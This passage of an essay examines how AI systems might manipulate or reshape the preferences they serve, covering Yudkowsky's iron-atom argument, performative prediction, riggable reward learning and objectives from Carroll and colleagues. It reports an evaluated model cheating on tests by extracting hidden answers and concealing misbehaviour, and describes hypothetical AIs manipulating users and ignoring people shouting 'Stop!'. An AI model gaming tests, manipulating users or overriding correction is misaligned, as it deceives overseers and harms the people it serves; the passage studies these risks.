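Manipulation requires another agent with an aim, whereas value capture can happen without anyone intending to change a person's values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes several tests for distinguishing manipulation from permissible ways of changing preferences. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to influences that work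 without a person's awareness, because she then can't correctly understand why she has the preference. On his account, causing an addiction is unacceptable, but learning and character planning are fine.

Colburn's test seems both too strict and too lenient for defining manipulation. Most people do not know why they like the smell of coffee, but that does not mean anyone manipulated them. A user of the app might understand exactly how the streak counter works and still be unable to resist it. Sunstein's test is more useful here. An agent manipulates a person, then, when it uses influence to change her preferences for an aim of its own, even a kind one, without adequately engaging her capacity to reflect on whether she has reason to change them.

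When someone persuades her with reasons, she can assess them. If a neighbour says conversation will improve her Spanish faster than the app, she can try it, and change her mind again if it doesn't work. The company's evening reminder that her streak is about to end is also true, but it is no reason to think another lesson would do her good.

It is sometimes hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. Suppose a woman with bowel cancer refuses an operation that would probably save her life, because it would leave her with a permanent colostomy. Her surgeon introduces her to a man who has had one for ten years and is cheerful about it, and she changes her mind. The meeting gives her relevant evidence, since healthy people tend to underestimate how well they would adapt. But the surgeon chose the most cheerful patient he knew, didn't tell her so, and expected her to be swayed mostly by the man's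 charm. Introducing her to several typical patients would have been persuasion, and hiring an actor would have been manipulation. This case falls between the two, because she thought carefully about true information that the surgeon had selected to get the answer he wanted. Engaging someone's capacity to reflect is a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't specify how much is enough.

### Which altered preferences still track the good

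A preference passes the test in the tracking argument if it would tend to be different if the good were different. The fox's preference fails, because he would have called the grapes sour however sweet they were. But many patients' preferences pass, at least in part. The people with Crohn's disease gave severe disease a value of 0.73 and mild disease 0.87, so their valuations still depended on how bad the disease was. Their difference of 0.14 was smaller than the public's 0.23, which might mean that patients had become less sensitive to severity or that the public exaggerated it. In *Happily Hopeless*, too, patients with more troublesome symptoms reported lower life satisfaction. Adaptation may have raised these patients' ratings without stopping the ratings from depending on their condition.

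Preferences that a metric has captured are usually only as good a guide as the metric. The man who wants a lower blood pressure reading will tend to want what is good for his heart, as long as the reading is accurate and he doesn't lower it in some harmful way. The couple with the Fitbits will want to walk further even when an evening with their friends would do them more good. Someone who uses the same wristband but regularly checks how she feels has a preference that tracks her health better, because she will stop counting steps if it isn't helping.

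A manipulated preference can track the good through the judgement of the person who produced it, just as the daughter's love of swimming can. The woman's decision to have the operation is evidence that it is good for her, even if the surgeon manipulated her into it, provided he would have advised against it had the scans shown it was pointless. Whether he was entitled to influence her this way is a separate question.

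## The argument that a superintelligent system would change what people want

The surgeon changed his patient's mind because he thought the operation would save her life. A system built only to satisfy preferences could have a different reason to change them, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a powerful system would change preferences for that reason, with disastrous results.

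### Iron atoms and two calculators

Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who builds an AI on the principle "Do what I want". The programmer has a weak desire for something, X, which is hard to obtain. The AI could give him a strong desire for something else, Y, which is easy to make. It scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
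| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

The figures fit a rule that multiplies the amount of the thing the programmer wants by 1 if his desire is weak and by 2 if it is strong. If the AI leaves him as he is, it can score 20. Making Y without changing him scores nothing, and so does changing him and then supplying X. But if the AI makes him want Y and then supplies Y, it scores 60. Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. If the score keeps rising with the number of atoms, the AI has a reason to turn everything else into iron too.

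Yudkowsky explains the mistake with two imaginary calculators. Someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on each. The first calculates 2 + 3, so only 5 is correct. The second calculates what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct, whether 5, 9 or 400.

He thinks people are like the calculator that does the sum. When a woman asks what she should do, she is asking something like how to keep her friends from harm, or how everyone could have more fun, and an answer can be wrong even if she accepts it. An AI that satisfies whatever preferences people end up with is like the other calculator, because it can succeed with any preferences as long as the world matches them.

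The programmer can't write down the right question, because it is extremely complicated and he can't directly see the parts of his brain that contain it. He wants the AI to find the question in him and answer it. But if he rewards the AI whenever its answer matches what he asks, he also rewards it for changing what he asks.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people do sometimes make their own desires easier to satisfy. Ascetics learn to want less, and most of us would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that such people change only their means and keep their ultimate ends. Someone who takes the pill probably does so to be healthy, and she would have no similar reason to take a pill that made her want iron atoms.

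The philosopher Toby Ord asked what the fixed question would be for someone who is open to argument. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes the way she responds to arguments. Hearing those arguments could therefore change her preferences without changing the question, but an AI that rewired her brain against her will would replace the question.

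### The premises

The argument doesn't depend on iron or on a single programmer. In general form it has five premises:

1. The system's objective has a changing reference, meaning that it refers to whatever preferences exist when the outcome gets its score.
2. The system can change people's preferences.
3. Some of the preferences it could give them are easier to satisfy than the ones they have.
4. By the system's own objective, changing the preferences costs less than it gains.
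5. The system pursues its objective hard enough to find this route and take it.

It follows that the system will give people preferences that are easier to satisfy. According to the tracking argument, satisfying these preferences is no evidence of a good outcome, because the system chose them for being easy to satisfy.

A designer can easily give a system a changing reference by accident. Suppose she tells it to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The system can influence those instructions, and it is more likely to succeed if the user asks for a recipe than if he asks for a cure for cancer, so it has a reason to get him to ask for recipes. Yudkowsky's *User maximization* (2016) states the general principle that if the user's instructions are a variable inside the formula rather than a constant outside it, the designer has told the system to optimise the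 user.

With many objectives, a system can't raise its score by changing what people want. For example, a reward model that developers trained on last year's comparisons stays the same while it scores a chatbot's answers. Changing what users want could raise the chatbot's score only if the developers collected new comparisons from those users.

The premise that a superintelligent system could change people's preferences is hard to deny, since even an app company can change them by adding a counter to its app. The system would still need some contact with people to do this.

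There are almost always other preferences that would be easier to satisfy than the ones people have. This premise fails only where the system can already satisfy everyone completely and with certainty. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an AI that made people want whatever already existed, such as thin clouds of hydrogen, which it would not have to supply. Another asked what an AI could do for a billion people who each wanted an Olympic gold medal. It might invent a billion events, but if each person wanted to be the best runner in the world, no amount of power could satisfy them all unless the AI changed what they wanted.

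Whether the AI gains by trying to change what the programmer wants depends on the scores and the chance of success. Suppose the AI in the table tries to make the programmer want iron, and scores 0 if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected score is 60*p*, which is more than the 20 it would get without trying whenever *p* is above one third. The AI would therefore make the attempt even if the chance of failure were almost two thirds.

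The AI's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it gets its score every day, and that changing the programmer takes a year in which it scores nothing. It loses 365 × 20, or 7,300. Afterwards it gains an extra 40 a day, so it recovers the loss in about six months. An AI that counted only the coming week would leave him alone. The programmer's resistance and the chance that he would switch the AI off also count against the attempt, but only because they could lower the AI's score, and his wish not to be changed stops affecting that score once he no longer has it.

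Someone could accept all five premises and still deny the further step. On the version of the constitutive view that counts actual preferences, the programmer is very well off among his iron atoms. One of Yudkowsky's readers said he wouldn't mind being "blissed out by iron atoms", though most people would. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference induced by a system is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment that a person endorses on reflection and can revise.

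### Three repairs

Yudkowsky considers three ways to repair the design and rejects them all.

One proposed fix is to limit the score, or to make the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things. Suppose the AI scores 1 if he gets what he wants and 0 if he doesn't. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would still do better if he wanted something it could supply with greater certainty. If he wants X, which the AI has a 95% chance of obtaining, and the AI is practically certain of obtaining iron, then reliably changing him to want iron raises its expected score from 0.95 to about 1.

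This is correct, but the limit still helps. With it, the AI would try to change the programmer only if its chance of success were above 95%, rather than above one in three, and a small extra drawback could make the attempt pointless. A limited score therefore protects him fairly well from a clumsy system, though not from one that could change him without fail.

Nick Bostrom makes a related point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to one of its chapters, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips would always gain more by becoming surer that there were ten than by stopping. Some readers of the guide would prefer a system that accepts any plan that is good enough, as people usually do, and so wouldn't keep working for the last fraction of a percent of certainty. But a plan to change the programmer might also be good enough, and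 the rule wouldn't exclude it.

Another proposed fix is to forbid the AI from modifying the programmer. Yudkowsky replies that the AI could then never talk to the programmer, because talking to people modifies them. This is a good objection to a literal ban, since even a weather forecast can change what someone wants to wear. But a designer could limit how much the system changes people, or in what ways. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a system that tries to improve people's well-being within limits set by their "meta-preferences" about how it may change them. These limits cover how far it can shift a person's preferences or beliefs, and whether it can create conflict between their short-term wants and longer-term values.

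Someone has to measure those shifts, and a powerful optimiser would tend to find the changes that the measure missed. Even under a rule that allowed only true statements, it could choose the order in which people heard them, and ten facts have 3,628,800 possible orders. Yudkowsky points out in the discussion of his essay that people might end up with different values if they heard the same things in a different order, and that a superintelligent system could search a huge number of sequences.

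The last repair forbids particular methods of changing the programmer. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would then have a reason to look for methods that weren't on the list. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies recounts a series of examples from Bostrom. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces in a smile. They forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Each new rule removes one method but doesn't reduce the AI's reason to find another.

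A list of banned methods can still be useful with a weaker optimiser. If the app company had banned streak counters and evening reminders, its managers might well have gone back to commissioning lessons. The reply is much stronger when the optimiser can think of methods that nobody writing the list could think of.

Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that, as a general rule, a flawed design can't be patched. All three repairs still define the AI's goal by preferences that change, but another reader suggested defining it by what people valued before the AI started running. The goal then depends on values that don't change, which removes the first premise.

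### Heroin, and a machine that is unsure

Fixing the reference doesn't protect against every mistake about what people want. In one example that writers on AI safety use to explain Goodhart's Curse, programmers define human values by reference to human brains but get the definition slightly wrong. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's behaviour as evidence of their values. If they warn it not to kill the cat, it takes notice. Later it scans a brain in molecular detail and works out that, by this definition, people want heroin more than anything else. When it starts to supply heroin and they shout "Stop!", it carries on, because it can't learn anything from their shouting that it hasn't already learned from the scan.

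The AI in this case can get a high score without changing anyone's preferences. The error is in how the definition interprets the brains people already have, so the programmers would get the same result if they referred to brains as they were before the AI existed. The heroin would also hide the mistake, because people who became addicted really would want more.

This case shows a risk in a proposal that the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should begin uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Under suitable assumptions, a machine that is unsure what people want has no incentive to stop them switching it off, because it can learn about their preferences from that decision. But the AI with the brain scan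 was also unsure at first, and its uncertainty protected people only until it had learned everything its mistaken definition required.

One of the unsolved problems Russell lists is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. He thinks social media already provide a similar example. He says algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable, and that this may be contributing to political extremism. He supports the claim with a magazine article he co-wrote, so it needs better evidence before it can be treated as established.

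### Understanding what people mean

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote before language models could hold a conversation. Current models usually interpret requests as people intend them, and if a user asks one for help making a friend smile, it will probably suggest a joke. This seems to count against stories in which an AI paralyses people's faces into smiles.

Bostrom anticipated this reply in *Superintelligence 12*. He answers that the AI would know what its programmers meant, but its goal would be to make people smile, not to do what they meant. Critics respond that he assumed the programmers would have to write the goal before the AI understood anything. Developers now start with a model that already has a good concept of happiness, so they could train it to pursue happiness.

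This is an improvement on the situation Bostrom described, but the developers still have to connect the concept to the model's behaviour. They mostly do this by rewarding what raters notice and tests measure. A model can therefore understand exactly what its developers want and still learn to do something else.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found a clear case in June 2026, when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results it estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it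 hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

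The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all of the cheating, because METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. Some of it may have had more to do with unclear instructions, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often the model cheats. The result is good evidence that a system can understand a task and not do it as intended. It provides no evidence that the model would change what people want, because the model tampered with the tests rather than influencing the people who ran them.

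A more radical objection is that training doesn't give a system an objective at all. On this view, a reward adjusts the model by strengthening whatever processes led to the rewarded behaviour. A developer who rewards a model for satisfying users doesn't thereby create a system that tries to satisfy users. The trained model may instead have a collection of habits and aims, none of which it pursues to the limit, in which case the fifth premise is false.

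This is a strong objection to the story about iron atoms. No model will have been rewarded in training for turning the world into iron, so a system would do that only if it had an aim of its own and planned how to achieve it. The objection is weaker when applied to small influences on users. If a model sometimes encourages people to want things it does well, and they then give it better ratings, training will strengthen the habit even if the model has no aim. Developers who keep whichever version of a product scores best can have the same effect, as the app company's managers did. A system without a single objective is not necessarily safe either, because some of its aims may be harmful.

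Another hopeful argument is that nobody can write a complicated goal in advance, so a superintelligent system would have to learn its goals. Learning goals means reasoning about them, and a system that reasoned well enough might end up with good ones. But the system would need some rule for what counts as evidence about its goals, and good reasoning from a bad rule can lead to bad goals, as it did for the AI that supplied heroin.

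### Becoming easier to predict

An AI system may also change people's preferences without planning to. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann considers assistants that have to predict what a person wants because she can't specify everything herself. Such an assistant will seem to improve if it learns more about her or if her wants become simpler. Ammann imagines a user who used to enjoy trying new dishes, but whose assistant narrows her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries.

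Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They define the performative risk of a model with settings θ as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

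where ℓ is the error the model makes on a case Z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using the model. Since θ appears twice, there are two ways to reduce the error. A developer can make the forecasts fit people better, or make people fit the forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a woman who orders dinner through an assistant. When the assistant forecasts a 50% chance that she will want a burger, she orders one 70% of the time. For every ten percentage points the forecast rises above 50%, she becomes two points more likely to order one, perhaps because the assistant moves burgers up the menu. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a burger as 1 and anything else as 0.

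| How the developers choose the forecast | Forecast | How often she orders a burger | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit it to the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Keep refitting it to new records | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Choose the lowest error after release | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the forecasts had no influence on her, the lowest possible error would be 0.21. All three methods have a lower error than that, although none reveals anything more about her tastes. The developers who keep refitting the forecast get 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, until it settles at 75%. They only correct the forecast each time and never try to influence her. The developers who choose the forecast with the lowest error after release end up with one that is too high. They accept this inaccuracy because the higher forecast pushes her further towards the burger and makes her more predictable.

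Checking the forecasts against her orders would not reveal the influence, since a forecast of 75% is exactly right once she orders a burger 75% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes while making forecasts that no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Like the calculator that predicts its own display, these predictors help make their own forecasts correct.

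How much a firm can gain in this way depends on how much it can influence people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this influence by the largest average change in users' data that any action available to the firm would cause. They prove that this measure limits how much better a firm can do by steering people than by learning from existing data. In their model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user has the most power, and competition reduces that power, sometimes to nothing. A personal assistant that handled someone's meals, messages and shopping would presumably have a good deal of this power.

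A researcher who commented on Ammann's essay disputed that AI systems generally try to make people more predictable. He argued that most recommender systems choose the item a user is most likely to click on now. Misleading headlines get clicks but may make the user less predictable later. Systems that plan over many steps do have an incentive to influence people, but they might do best with users whose wants kept changing, as long as each want was easy to satisfy. Ammann largely agreed, and added that much of the pressure comes from firms that profit from predictable customers.

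The effect can also go the other way in the dinner example. If higher forecasts put the woman off burgers as much as they attracted her before, refitting would settle at 67% and the error would rise to 0.222, making her harder to predict. Even if her orders become more regular, her preferences may not have changed, because she may just be choosing what is at the top of the menu. A better test is whether she would still order the burger from a menu the assistant had not arranged.

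## Formal models of systems that can influence the preferences they serve

Yudkowsky's programmer ended up wanting iron atoms because the AI's objective depended on whatever he wanted when the AI scored the outcome. Researchers have built mathematical models in which they can vary which preferences the objective depends on. In the simplest models, a person's preferences never change, and the system only has to learn them. In others, the system can change her preferences, and the designer has to choose which ones count.

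### When what a person wants is fixed

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ (theta) that represents her preferences. Only she knows θ. The system starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues defined a game of this kind in 2016, which gives mathematical form to Russell's proposal that machines should begin unsure of what people want.

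Suppose an assistant thinks a woman is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Tea scores 10 if she wants it, and coffee scores 6 if she wants it, because the coffee machine is unreliable. The wrong drink scores 0, and any conversation subtracts 1.

| What the assistant does | Score if her first preference counts | Score if her latest preference counts |
|---|---|---|
| Serves tea without asking | 5 | 5 |
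| Asks, then serves what she wants | 7 | 7 |
| Talks her into wanting tea, then serves it | 4 | 9 |

An assistance game uses the middle column, because θ never changes. Persuasion is then the worst of the three options. It also destroys information, because a woman's request for tea is not evidence about θ if the assistant talked her into it. Persuasion is the best option in the right-hand column, and the assistant doesn't need to know what she wanted at first.

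This protection depends on θ being fixed, but real preferences change. If the woman goes off tea next year, a system that assumes one fixed θ can explain the change only as an error in its earlier estimate or a mistake she is making now. If its model of her also leaves out its own influence, it will treat the results of that influence as evidence of what she wanted all along.

### Learning that a system can steer

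*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that learns its reward function while acting on what it has learned so far. Its example is a boy who asks a parent whether he should become a banker or a doctor and accepts whichever answer he gets. A banker's rewards are easier to obtain, so success is worth 10 if banking is the right career and 1 if medicine is.

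Whether he is really learning depends on what his parents would say:

| What the boy believes about his parents | Chance that he ends up aiming at banking | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say either | 50%, whichever parent he asks | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50%, whichever parent he asks | Unriggable but influenceable |
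| His mother will say banker and his father doctor | 100% if he asks his mother, 0% if he asks his father | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not alter. It is unriggable if the system's actions make no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over what it might observe. In symbols, let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations, and let π be a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if

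Σ P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

where e(h) is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the system gives them after *h*.

In the last row of the table, the boy chooses his career by choosing whom to ask, and he will ask his mother. He would do so even if asking her lowered his reward by an extra point whichever career was right. Asking his father would then be one point better under either the banker's or the doctor's reward function. But the boy compares 9 as a banker with 1 as a doctor, so he gives up the extra point to get the easier goal.

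This breaks a rule of probability, that nobody can expect evidence to move her belief in a direction she has chosen. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

A person's current belief about a fixed fact should equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after new evidence, weighted by their probability. If a woman thinks rain is 50% likely, and there is an even chance that the forecast will raise this to 90%, the other possible forecast must lower it to 10%. If she already knew that the forecast would leave her at 90%, she should be at 90% now. The boy knows that asking his mother will make him certain about banking and asking his father will make him certain about medicine. If their answers were evidence about a fixed fact, his current belief in banking would have to be both 100% and 0%. An unriggable process obeys this rule,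 because each new observation leaves the expected reward function unchanged on average.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example in a small simulated grid where the agent could walk to either parent, some money or a stethoscope. Each turn reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, its rule gave equal weight to both careers, so it took the money and calculated its reward as 4.9. The correct reward function gave it −0.1, and would have given it 0.9 for fetching the stethoscope.

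An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its reward will depend on a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

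Their remedy is to make the reward function depend on something the system can't affect. If people tell a system to maximise the reward described in an envelope they sealed an hour ago, it can't influence the contents, but if they will seal the envelope an hour from now, it can write the contents itself. They could also refer to what they would have written in an hour if they had never switched the system on. The system can still write its own message, but it can't learn from that message what they would otherwise have written.

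To make a learning process unriggable, people have to get a great deal right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. The system can influence people through the same channel they use to correct it. But fixing the target in advance also prevents the people who set it from revising it, and they may have good reasons to change their minds.

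### A model in which the reward changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that θ is fixed. They extend a standard model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. Their version, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, is

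M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of possible conditions of the person herself, each written θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to that step.

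The system can influence the person because, under T, an action can change θ as well as the world. Two versions of the same person may score the same step differently, and the definition doesn't specify which version's score counts. The designer decides this by choosing an objective U, which gives a number to each complete history of states, conditions and actions.

θ covers more than preferences in the strict sense. It includes beliefs, moods and biases, because the methods researchers use to infer rewards from behaviour can't reliably separate these from what a person wants.

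Carroll and colleagues prove that one can always use an ordinary Markov decision process instead, treating θ as one more fact about the world, provided each state records the whole history so far. But the proof takes U as given, so the designer must already have decided whose scores count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later stops, he goes back to normal. Bob scores a conspiracy theory at −100 when he is normal and at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist.

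Suppose the designer adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, each based on what he wants at the time. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 once and +100 at each of the other H − 1 steps, for a total of 100(H − 2). Suppose also that normal Bob gives doing nothing a score of 10 per step, the figure Carroll and colleagues use in a second example that they call mathematically identical.

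| Number of steps H | Always shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence pays from the third step. It would do so even if doing nothing scored 0.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy for it makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing. Their Theorem 1 gives a general condition for this in finite cases with two reward functions, where each action has only one possible result and nobody can undo the change. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could be without it, then adding up her scores, each by the reward function she has at that step, creates an influence incentive for any system that plans far enough ahead. As with the programmer and the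 iron atoms, the system takes a loss once and gains at every later step. The theorem does not quite cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies to him.

A defender of this objective could reply that −100 is too mild. If Bob objects to years of conspiracy theories, his first score should reflect all of them. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop escalating.

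Another of their examples is harder to defend. A woman gives the system 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. She prefers that it do nothing, by the same margin, both before and after she is influenced. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 185. The system gains by raising the scores she gives to both options.

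Making the system plan less far ahead would have protected Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying systems that plan further ahead. But a system that plans further ahead may learn to get people addicted because doing so increases its long-term reward.

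It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a company always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keeps retraining the predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, the system will eventually choose as a long-term planner would, even though it makes one choice at a time.

### Eight objectives

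Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose scores should count. In the formulas below, r_θ(t) stands for the score that a person in condition θ gives to step *t*. Her condition is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step *t*, and θ_H at the end. Each sum runs over all the steps, and the system maximises the expected value of the sum.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | How it fails |
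|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r_θt(t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Pays the system to turn people into higher scorers |
| Final | Σ r_θH(t) | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence can pay even over one step |
| Initial | Σ r_θ₀(t) | Later preferences don't count, so there seems to be no reason to change them | Causes lock-in, and can still push people away from θ₀ |
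| Natural shifts | Σ over *t* and θ of P(θ_t = θ, if the system does nothing) · r_θ(t) | People change anyway, and the objective should keep up | Gives up on improving those changes, and can still push people away from them |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r_θt(t), using only policies that leave θ to develop as it would under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves the system little it can do |
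| Myopic | r_θt(t) for the present step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit future preferences | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Σ r_θ*(t) for one chosen θ* | Some preferences, perhaps idealised ones, are the right ones | Somebody has to choose θ*, and the system can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | No sum; it looks for a policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that nobody can improve for one θ without loss to another | No version of the person should lose because the system exists | Often allows only inaction |

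The first two have a changing reference and the third has a fixed one. Carroll and colleagues think existing methods resemble several of these objectives, though the match depends on simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that plan over many steps come close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

### Lock-in, and the man who became a poet

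The initial objective, which counts only Bob's first preferences, seems to be the natural repair for the argument about iron atoms. Under this objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns −100 at every step, so the system doesn't do it.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences. By those preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow returns to normal and asks the system to stop, it will draw him back, because it still uses the scores he gave at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

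Lock-in can also happen with more ordinary preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a patient who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot will keep encouraging those habits, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Even a system that evaluates outcomes only by a person's initial preferences can have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he has never pursued it. An AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but if he became a poet, he would come to hate it.

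A life of poetry scores higher than his current life by his initial preferences, so the best policy is to motivate him and to keep motivating him once he wants to give up. As a poet, he scores each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that this score could be arbitrarily low without changing the system's policy, because his later scores don't count.

The system gains nothing from Derek's dislike of poetry. He comes to dislike it only as a side effect of the life he wanted. Removing the reward for changing a preference therefore doesn't remove every reason to do things that change it.

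Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, which is a fair defence of motivating him to begin with. It is a much weaker defence of pushing him on for years after he has tried the life and rejected it, because his new preference may reflect something he has learned.

The examples of Bob and Derek pull in opposite directions:

| Objective | What the system does with normal Bob | What it does with Derek |
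|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Motivates him until the last step |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Motivates him throughout |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Motivates him throughout |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Motivates him throughout |
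| Privileged | Depends on the chosen θ* | Depends on the chosen θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

### Letting every possible self object

The constrained real-time and ParetoUD objectives are the only ones under which the system leaves both men alone, regardless of the designer's other choices. ParetoUD is more permissive in one respect, because it allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that no reachable version of the person scores the policy below inaction.

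Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, though the rule gives no reason to prefer one. Unlike the real-time objective, the rule doesn't require comparing the strength of one self's preferences with another's.

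In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. Each conspiracy theory the system shows him lowers normal Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, and the system can't make up for this later because doing nothing already gets his highest score. Both versions of Bob have a veto. The conspiracy theorist would lose by inaction, but this doesn't count as a loss under the rule because it compares policies only with inaction.

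An action is vetoed if Bob would score it below doing nothing in any condition the system could put him in, even if the system never puts him in that condition. Suppose the system could also show Bob a reliable news report, which he would score 5 points above doing nothing as he is now, but 5 points below if he were a conspiracy theorist. The rule forbids the report because the system could make him a conspiracy theorist.

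So the more ways a system has of changing people, the fewer actions the rule permits. A superintelligent system that could produce almost any preference would have to satisfy almost every preference, and little besides inaction would pass. Designers could reduce the number of preferences it must satisfy by removing some of its means of influence, which would be a useful precaution anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

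### Ignoring one route to a high score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a system that can affect people's preferences but is not rewarded for doing so. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it on purpose. Its main example is a user's preferences.

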